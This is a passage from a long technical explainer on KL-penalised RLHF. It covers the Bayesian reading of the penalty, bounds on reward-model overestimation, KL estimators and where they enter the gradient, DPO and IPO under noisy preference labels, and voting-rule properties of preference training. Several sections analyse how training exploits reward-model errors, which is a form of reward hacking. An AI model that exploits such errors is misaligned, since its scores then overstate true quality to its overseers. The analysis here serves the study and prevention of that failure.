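| 0.25 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.18 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the best policy would give the third response every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because people want a language model to produce varied text and express uncertainty.

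"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" presents the main benefit of the Bayesian reading as the separation of two decisions. The designer first chooses a target distribution, such as the default with all responses containing swear words removed, and then chooses how to approximate it. Two options are to use reinforcement learning or to sample from the default and discard unacceptable responses.

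Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, extends the reading to a third method, which samples responses from the default and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. At β = 0.25, one copy of the third response above counts as much as 55 copies of the first. The weighted method minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's responses, whereas reinforcement learning minimises the reverse. Both have the same optimum if the network can represent the target exactly. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, the weighted method did about as well as standard ones. It depends on the default producing some good responses, since weighting cannot help a response that is never sampled.

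The Bayesian interpretation offers little help with choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Like the exponentiated values in the shop example, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ does not depend on how much data supports the reward $r$.

Korbak and colleagues also mention a pattern they could not explain, which is that average reward in experiments by Bai and colleagues rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Later work explains much of this by how rewards are distributed under the default. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the gain over the default is at most $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if rewards under the default have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues,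 2026) shows that the best policy's gain is exactly β times the sum of the reverse and forward divergences. In the example at β = 0.25, that is 0.25 × (1.06 + 1.11) = 0.54, the difference between 0.79 and 0.25. When rewards under the default are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain equals Mroueh's upper bound.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target has a simple form. Let c be the probability that the default answers correctly. The target's probability of a right answer is then

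$$\mu=\frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-c+c\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

so the odds of being right rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. As in the path-planning task, right answers keep the ratios they had in the default. As β falls towards zero, the target tends to the default conditioned on being right, which is the distribution one would get by sampling from the default until the checker accepts an answer.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this limit and explains why it matters. Without a penalty, a policy that always repeats one right answer scores as well as a policy that gives many different right answers. A small penalty favours the fully correct policy closest to the default. If the default is right with probability c, that policy's divergence from it is only log(1/c), or 2.3 nats when c is 10%.

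The formula also shows how much the effect of β depends on the default. To make the target right 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the default is right 10% of the time, 0.45 if it is right half the time, and infinite if it is right 90% of the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing μ, estimating c by checking a batch of the default's answers, and then calculating β from the two. But c is an average over prompts, which differ in difficulty. With β = 0.23, the target would be right about 99% of the time on a prompt where the default succeeds half the time, but only about 45% of the time on one where it succeeds once in a hundred.

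A real network may be unable to represent this target, and a small β can then make its outputs much less varied. Dymetman shows this with three-symbol sequences from an alphabet of three, where a sequence is right if its first and last symbols match. The default was right about 35% of the time. The policy had to choose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it had no access to the first symbol when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1, it gave 97% to just one of them. The default conditioned on being right would have given about 49% to the other six right sequences.

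Among policies of this restricted kind, the one closest to the conditioned default in forward KL was more varied, but it was right only 39% of the time. Dymetman argues that the same pressure helps explain why reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt but reduces its chance of finding a right answer in many attempts. The argument for large models is qualitative, and the toy experiment does not measure how much of their lost variety comes from this pressure.

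### Why the penalty limits overestimation

With a learned reward, the main danger is that training finds responses the reward model overrates. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, that is, its score minus the true reward. Assume that the errors average zero over the default's responses and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t\,e(y)}\big]\le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every } t .$$

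Normal errors with standard deviation σ satisfy this with equality.

The bound on overestimation follows from the formula for the best policy. For any reward r, the maximum of expected reward minus β times the divergence is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Now treat the error itself as the reward. No policy π can exceed that maximum, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{e(y)/\beta}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

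where the second step uses the sub-Gaussian condition with t = 1/β. Moving the penalty to the right-hand side gives

$$\text{overestimation}\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This inequality holds for every β. The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 2, the best β is 0.25, both terms are 0.5, and the policy's average score exceeds its true reward by at most 1.0.

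The inequality holds for all policies at once, including one that training selected because of the errors. It can also be rearranged:

$$\text{true reward}\;\ge\;\text{estimated reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward maximises a lower bound on the true reward. This justifies the penalty without treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as a likelihood.

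The bound is nearly tight when the scores are pure noise. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, choosing the highest-scoring of n samples from the default (best-of-n) gives a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For ten samples this is 1.40, so overestimation is at most 1.68σ. In the earlier winner's curse calculation, the exact overestimation for ten equally good options with normal errors was 1.54σ.

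When scores also contain real information, the overestimation is smaller. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normal under the default, with variances of 0.75 and 0.25. At β = 0.5, the best policy has a divergence of 2 and an estimated gain of 2.0, of which 1.5 is real and 0.5 is error. The bound on the error is 1.0.

In that example the true reward keeps rising as β falls, but an error in the reward model can make it fall. In the last column of the table above, the reward model gives the third response a score of 1 when its true value is 0. As β falls, the true reward rises slightly until β is about 0.5 and then drops below the default's, while the average score keeps rising. An error of this size multiplies the odds of the third response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the general formula for the lost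 reward, in which the error is also divided by β inside an exponential.

They also prove that averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and average zero. In the bound above, averaging four such models halves σ and therefore the worst-case overestimation. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, and reward models trained from the same base model may share many.

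Their results also give a way to predict the outcome before training. Let r be the training reward and r′ a better but more expensive score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r']=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[r'\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

so a designer can score a sample of default responses in both ways and estimate the target's true quality at any β. In tests that used one reward for both roles, the estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt. They needed more at small β, where a few high-scoring responses dominate the averages. (The paper's definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards in one term. The formula here follows its theorem.)

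The sub-Gaussian condition is essential, since a few rare responses with enormous errors can defeat the bound. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a different measure that makes the role of rare responses explicit. They bound the error by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\pi/\pi_0)^2\big]}$$

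when the default produced the training responses and the prompts come from the same source. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, this factor is 2.14 and the root-mean-square error is 0.32, so the bound is 0.68. The actual average error is 0.66. A policy can have a modest KL divergence and still have a very large factor, because squaring the ratio gives much more weight to responses that the default almost never produces.

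### Bounds for policies learned from finite data

The overestimation bound concerns errors in the reward. A policy can also overfit the particular prompts or logged decisions in its training data, even if every recorded reward is correct. PAC-Bayes theory deals with this problem. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designer fixes a prior distribution over policies before seeing the data, and training selects a second distribution, the posterior, without having to follow Bayes' rule. With high probability, the gap between average performance on n training examples and on new ones is then at most of order

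$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior})+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a prior centred on the language model before task-specific reinforcement learning.

The PAC-Bayes divergence compares distributions over whole policies, whereas the usual KL penalty compares distributions over responses. If the PAC-Bayes divergence is small, the KL penalty is also small for any single response. The reverse does not hold, so a small KL penalty in training does not by itself provide a PAC-Bayes guarantee.

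London and Sandler apply the theory to logged decisions in *Bayesian counterfactual risk minimization*. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on the weights of the policy that produced the logs. The divergence then depends on the squared distance between the new weights μ and the old weights μ₀, which leads to the penalty

$$\frac{\|\mu-\mu_0\|^2}{\sigma_0^2\,\tau\,(n-1)} .$$

Here σ₀² is the prior's variance and τ is a floor on the logged probabilities, which stops rare actions from getting huge weights in the estimate. Ten times as many logs make the penalty a tenth as strong, whereas a fixed β stays the same however many logs there are.

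The experiments tested the penalty on two sets of labelled images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. A logging policy trained on 1,000 images chose a label for each of the other images, and the log recorded only whether that label was right. Pulling the new policy's weights towards the logging policy's weights worked better than pulling them towards zero whenever the logging policy was better than random choice. Estimating the logging policy from its recorded choices barely reduced performance.

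The bound is too loose to certify these policies. With τ = 0.01 and about 59,000 logged decisions, it allows an error rate of more than 2 even if the weights do not move, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful here because it suggests the form of the penalty.

Two later papers tighten such bounds by choosing a better prior. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) notes that a prior can come from earlier tasks or behaviour, which reduces the divergence if the new policy resembles the old ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses the change that training made to the model and uses a prior that favours changes with short descriptions. For a change that takes b bits to describe, the standard bound on the gap is $\sqrt{(b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. With 10,000 training problems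 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 19 percentage points for a change of 1,000 bits, but a useless 590 points for a change of a million bits. A useful bound for a model with billions of weights therefore requires reducing the change to very few numbers.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the responses they sample. For each token, let ρ be the default's probability divided by the trained model's. The two common estimators are

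$$K1=-\log\rho,\qquad K3=\rho-1-\log\rho .$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition. K3 adds ρ − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the trained model's samples, so both estimators average to the KL divergence. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative.

The three-response policy at β = 0.25 shows how they differ. Treat each response as one token:

| Response | Default probability | Trained probability | K1 | K3 |
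|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.07 | −2.11 | 5.16 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| Average over the trained policy | | | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Programmers often prefer K3 because it is less noisy when the policy is near the default. At β = 1, its standard deviation in this example is 0.06, compared with 0.38 for K1. At β = 0.25, both have a standard deviation of about 1.2.

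Some programs also clip the log-ratio to between −τ and τ. With τ = 10, a response that has become a billion times likelier than under the default gets the same penalty as one that has become 22,000 times likelier. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data cannot remove. They also separate the noise due to prompts from the noise due to responses. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the noise due to responses, so it cannot make up for having too few prompts.

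### Adding the estimate to the reward or to the loss

An estimator with the right average can still push the model in the wrong direction. Training changes the model's weights along a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. For an estimate k averaged over the model's own samples, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi] .$$

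The first part describes how k changes on a given response, and the second describes how the mix of sampled responses changes. If a program adds k to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), automatic differentiation computes only the first part. If the program instead subtracts βk from the reward and treats k as a fixed number, it computes only the second part.

For K1, the first part is zero on average:

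$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]=\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0 .$$

The default drops out of this calculation because its probabilities do not depend on the weights being trained. K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. This argument requires on-policy samples, which are responses generated by the current model. With samples from an older copy, the average may not be zero, but it still does not depend on the default. K1 in the reward gives the full correct gradient, since the part it omits is zero.

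In the loss, K3 has the gradient of the forward KL divergence at each token, given the preceding text, which the trained model wrote. This pulls the model towards the default, but with a different penalty from the one in the objective. In the reward, K3 can push the model away from the default. For example, the first response in the table has become much rarer than under the default. Its K1 is −2.11, which acts as a bonus for producing it more often, but its K3 is 5.16, which acts as a large penalty and makes the response rarer still.

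Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH data set, using on-policy samples and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They evaluated the models on two sets of math problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
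|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some β for Qwen and at every β except 0.1 for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward did better for both Qwen and Llama. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the science questions. Llama's was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). These results do not show that K1 in the reward specifically protects abilities outside the training task.

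Comparing the two penalties at the same β may also not compare them at the same strength. Performance fell as β rose, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. Shah and colleagues found that forward KL stayed lower with K3 in the loss, but they do not regard this as an explanation of the difference in performance.

A third option is to put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. In a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1, K1 in the reward did best on mathematics and K3 in both places did best on science. Every version with a correct gradient did better than K3 in the loss alone.

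A correctly implemented penalty did not always help. When the group trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did better than those with β fixed at 0.1. The overestimation bound makes this unsurprising, because a program that checks answers perfectly has no reward error, so σ is zero and the penalty has no such error to protect against.

The penalty was more useful when the samples were out of date. In large training runs, one copy of the model often writes responses while another is trained, so the responses come from older weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way with β = 0.005 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training was unstable with no penalty, K1 in the loss, or K3 in the reward, but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH. None of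 the four gradients is exactly correct for old samples, so this evidence is purely experimental.

Even a correct gradient may leave the model far from the target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared trained models with the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model for safe responses. GRPO, the older standard algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and a method that trains directly on preference pairs all fell well short of that maximum. Best-of-n came close throughout, but it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest divergences. The comparisons measured how efficiently each method raises the training reward, not how good the responses are.

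Shah and colleagues recommend putting K1 in the reward. In the VeRL library, this means setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, it means choosing the `k1` estimator and leaving the KL loss option off. A simple test that can catch mistakes in any library is to take a model that has already moved away from the default, set every task reward to zero, and train on fresh samples. A working penalty should bring the model back towards the default, whereas K1 in the loss will leave it drifting at random.

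## Training on noisy human preferences

A designer can implement the KL penalty correctly and still train on wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report that 20% to 40% of the labels in preference data for language models are wrong. A stronger penalty reduces the influence of wrong labels by demanding more evidence for every departure from the default, but it reduces the influence of right labels just as much. In a standard method of training directly on labels, strengthening the penalty sometimes has no effect.

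### Where DPO hides the penalty

Most reward models assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y\text{ preferred to }y')=S\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad S(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

A difference of ln 4, or 1.39, means that 80% of labels favour y.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses the formula for the best KL-penalised policy in reverse. If π is proportional to $\pi_0e^{r/\beta}$, then r(y) equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. For a label that prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, let

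$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)},\qquad \text{loss}=-\log S(\beta h).$$

The log-ratio gap h measures how far training has moved this pair from the default. The loss has no separate KL term; the default enters the loss through h, and β determines how far the model must move to express a given preference. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then maximising its score with a KL penalty, provided the fitted rewards are finite.

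### One pair of responses

Suppose people compare only responses A and B, and a share p of the labels favours A. The average loss is then lowest where S(βh) = p, which gives

$$h=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If A is always better but 20% of the labels are flipped, h is ln(4)/β. At β = 0.5 the odds of A over B rise 16-fold, and at β = 0.1, a common setting, they rise about a million-fold.

If every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so the optimal h is infinite at any β. The fully trained model never gives response B, however strongly the default favoured it. A handicap protected the shop because the other algorithm's estimated advantage was finite, but no finite handicap can offset the infinite estimated advantage here.

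Azar and colleagues point out that this happens easily with few labels. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. A pair with a single label is always unanimous, even when the label is wrong. Real training is less extreme, because it stops after a limited number of steps and a network trained on many similar pairs cannot fit each one separately. In that case, early stopping and the other pairs, not β, limit h.

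Raising β is also a poor remedy for random flips when each pair has many labels, because the flips already shrink h. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that flipping a share ε of the labels changes DPO's fitted preference from P to P + (1 − 2P)ε, which is closer to one half. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, the fitted preference is 74%, and h falls from 2.20/β to 1.05/β, about as much as if β had doubled. A larger β would shrink h again without changing which response training favours.

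### A finite target

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error,

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

Each label now pulls the gap towards a finite target. If a share p of the labels favours A, the optimum is h = (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 0.5 and a default that gives A and B equal probability, the two methods compare as follows:

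| Labels that favour A | h under DPO | h under IPO | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 69% | 55% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 94% | 65% |
| 95% | 5.9 | 0.9 | 99.7% | 71% |
| 100% | infinite | 1.0 | 100% | 73% |

With IPO, the default policy can outweigh a wrong label. Suppose the default produces A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the only label wrongly favours B. DPO's optimum always produces B. IPO's optimum still produces A 77% of the time at β = 0.5, but only 6% at β = 0.1, so β again sets how much evidence is needed to move the policy away from the default. IPO does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, so it would limit the effect of a correct label favouring B just as much.

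Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO only on toy problems. With three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO put all its probability on the top response at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

A separate reward model may be safer than DPO. Designers usually regularise reward models, so the fitted rewards stay finite even when all the labels agree, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy.

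### Does a larger β help in practice?

Gao and colleagues tested this with DPO in 2024, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter judge model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model generated eight responses to each prompt. The researchers grouped these into four pairs and used the judge model to label each pair.

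They then added noise by flipping labels at random, making flips more likely when the judge's two scores were close, or adding normally distributed errors to the scores. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 50%. They measured success by how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

Win rate depended heavily on the amount of noise but little on its type. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% wrong labels, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons.

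Raising β did not offset the noise, and for summaries it sometimes made results worse. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made results worse. Filtering worked better when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the judge was at least 80% confident. This removed more than half of the data but improved results for both kinds of noise that depend on the scores. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear cases as among close ones. The filter used the same judge that defined the right answers, so a filter used in practice would probably do less well.

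These results are evidence against using DPO's β to correct for label noise. They leave open whether a stronger explicit KL penalty would help with a reward model trained on noisy labels. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to other training methods but did not test this. The overestimation bound for learned rewards suggests that the findings may not carry over. The best β in that bound is proportional to the reward model's error, so if noisy labels double the error, the best β at a given divergence also doubles. Testing this would require varying both the flip rate and β while training with a reward model.

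### Later experiments

Later work confirms that noise does harm, but it examines the effect of the data more than that of β. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama 3 models with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses while flipping up to half of the labels. The task was to prefer the right answer to questions about a behaviour, such as willingness to remove safety precautions. As more labels were flipped, accuracy held up well when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of question were far apart, and fell almost linearly when they were close together.

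IPO followed the same pattern as DPO. Accuracy depends only on the sign of h, and in the one-pair case the two losses always give h the same sign. Im and Li also show that, for poorly separated data, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithms, where ε is the fraction of flipped labels. Raising ε from 20% to 40% therefore requires about nine times as many labels.

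*PORT* (2026) reports that the score of plain preference optimisation on the Anthropic HH dialogue data fell from 0.45 to 0.38 as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%.

Reward models seem to tolerate randomly flipped preference labels fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% of labels randomly corrupted stayed competitive on two standard benchmarks with those trained on the original labels. Performance fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had labels that differed from the noiseless ones. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less tightly. Both results concern random errors, which can cancel out, rather than errors that labellers share.

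### Losses that model the noise

A designer can build an assumption about wrong labels into the loss instead of strengthening the penalty. The simplest version, conservative DPO (cDPO), treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε. Even a unanimous pair then has a finite optimum, ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is 2.2/β for ε = 10%. This restores the effect of the KL penalty but reduces the influence of every label.

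Robust DPO (rDPO) does the opposite and tries to undo the effect of the flips. Writing L(A) for the DPO loss on a label that favours A, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for such a label as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A)-\varepsilon\,L(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If people always prefer A and exactly 20% of the labels are flipped, the corrected loss averaged over the labels equals L(A), the loss for clean labels. The correction is therefore exact on average, but it also restores the infinite optimum. It does not protect a pair that has only one label. As ε approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero, which greatly magnifies small sampling errors.

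Liang and colleagues designed ROPO to limit the influence of individual labels that look wrong. DPO's gradient gives a label more weight the less probable that label is under the current model. If βh = −3, so the model ranks B above A, a label for A gets a weight of 0.95 and a label for B gets 0.05. The large weight speeds up learning when the label for A is right but increases the damage when it is wrong. ROPO gives less weight to very improbable labels and repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss. In tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, its win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were artificially flipped.

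Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and reverse suspicious labels. Their method uses the model's current h, compared with its recent average over other pairs, to divide each label's influence among three possibilities: right, flipped or a tie. They compared several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test. The table gives win rates against plain DPO trained on the original labels:

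| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.DPO (guards against unfavourable reweightings of the data) | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| RE-PO (estimates whether each label is right) | 47% | 48% | 41% | 39% |
| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

With 80 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of five or six points, so the gap between the last two rows is uncertain. ROPO was also much less consistent elsewhere. Over 57 combinations of model, data set and test, its average win rate against DPO was 46.7%, compared with 60.5% for PLC-DPO. (The runner-up, at 55.5%, has the label rDPO, but Cho and colleagues cite a different paper for it from the one that derived the noise correction, so it may be another method with the same abbreviation.)

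Robust losses can lower performance when the labels are good. In one task from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 on clean labels, against 40.0 for Dr.DPO and 35.3 for the paper's own method, DPO-PRO. With some noise, the order reversed, with DPO scoring 45.0, Dr.DPO 54.8 and DPO-PRO 63.9. A designer should therefore estimate the error rate before choosing such a loss, for example by having experts check a few hundred labels.

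### Mistakes and minority views

All these methods assume that a label is wrong if it disagrees with some true preference, but people also disagree with one another. If 20% of the labels favour B, it may be that everyone prefers A and one label in five is a mistake, or that a fifth of people prefer B. Both cases produce the same counts, so neither a KL penalty nor a DPO loss can distinguish them. In the second case, rDPO with ε = 20% would remove the minority's preference as though it were noise.

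To tell whether the B labels are slips or a real minority's preference, designers need to record who gave each label and ask some people to label the same pair twice. People who slipped will often contradict themselves, while those who prefer B will choose it both times.

Cho and colleagues checked their method on MultiPref, a data set with several people's labels for each pair. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 when everyone agreed, 0.090 when people disagreed and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are too small to identify individual disputed pairs.

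### How the default can erase a minority

Even if the reward model represents the population perfectly, the KL penalty can distort the split in preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the formula for the best policy. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the trained model's odds of A over B are the default's odds multiplied by $4^{1/\beta}$. The model reproduces the 80/20 split if β = 1 and the default gives A and B equal probability, but otherwise matches it only by coincidence. If the default gives A a probability of only 1%, the trained model at β = 1 gives it about 4%, although most people prefer A. At β = 0.1 with an even default, the trained model almost never produces B.

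Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the default often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a response's probability falls with every extra token.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which amounts to a uniform default. To avoid gibberish, it keeps the KL penalty for responses that are very unlikely under the original default. The divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In another Llama setting, average response length nearly doubled. The remedy also discards the default's information about which fluent responses are better, and relies on the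 reward model instead.

Whether a model should reproduce a split among labellers depends on the question. A restaurant chain that asks about customers' tastes needs to know that 20% want the vegan dish. But if 20% of labellers chose the wrong drug dose, the model should not give that dose 20% of the time.

### Which preferences win

When people disagree, the training method also acts as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often each response beats a random alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven of the 15 pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so the reward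 model ranks red first although three of the five people like blue best.

The KL penalty doesn't correct this. If the default policy is uniform, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives a policy that answers red 51% of the time and blue 38% at β = 1, and red 95% of the time at β = 0.1.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this result by looking for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison. Without a penalty, it would always answer blue, which beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and the two people who prefer red would never get the answer they prefer. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that represents groups in proportion to their size, with an adjustable trade-off between proportionality and choosing the option that beats every other option.

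*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that regularisation improves the formal fairness properties of the voting rule behind Nash learning. But the Borda rule behind standard reward models still fails key requirements with regularisation.

In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) calculate how strong the penalty, β, must be for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) to be monotone, meaning that moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes it less likely. Nash learning is monotone only if β is at least 3/8, or 1/8 when everyone ranks all the responses. The researchers who introduced Nash learning reported experiments with β = 0.008. In one example with real rankings and β = 0.01, moving a response up in one person's ranking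 cut its probability from 59% to 45%.

DPO is monotone at every β, but adding a person who ranks a response first can still make that response less likely, because that person's ranking of the other responses changes the fitted rewards of those responses too. In one example at β = 0.1, adding such a person reduced the response's probability from 87% to 27%. Holliday and colleagues examined 1,399 sets of real rankings, each with four responses and about 17 people. Among the sets where one person could noticeably change the result, this failure occurred in 14% to 20% at β = 0.1 and in up to 22% at β = 0.5. A stronger penalty removed Nash learning's failures of monotonicity but not this problem with DPO.

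DPO has one advantage that fits with treating the default as a prior. If a designer trains on two batches of rankings in turn, using the result of the first stage as the default for the second, DPO's optimum is the same whichever batch comes first, as with Bayesian updating. Nash learning doesn't guarantee this, and in one real example, reversing the order of the batches moved nearly all the probability from one response to another.

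## Choosing how strong the penalty should be

The right penalty strength depends on how noisy the estimates are, how large the real differences are, and how often the default is right. A designer who knew all three could calculate the best strength, but most don't, so they compare several strengths on held-out data or decide in advance how far the policy may move from the default.

### The best handicap in the running example

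Write s for the standard error of the estimated difference (0.03), d for the true gap (0.02) and p for the share of queries on which the default, algorithm A, is better. On a given query, let g be B's estimated advantage. It has a normal distribution centred on d if B is better and on −d if A is better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that B is better are

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{e^{-(g-d)^2/(2s^2)}}{e^{-(g+d)^2/(2s^2)}}=\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{2dg/s^2}.$$

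Either mistake costs d, so the shop should use B when these odds exceed one, which means

$$g>\frac{s^2}{2d}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

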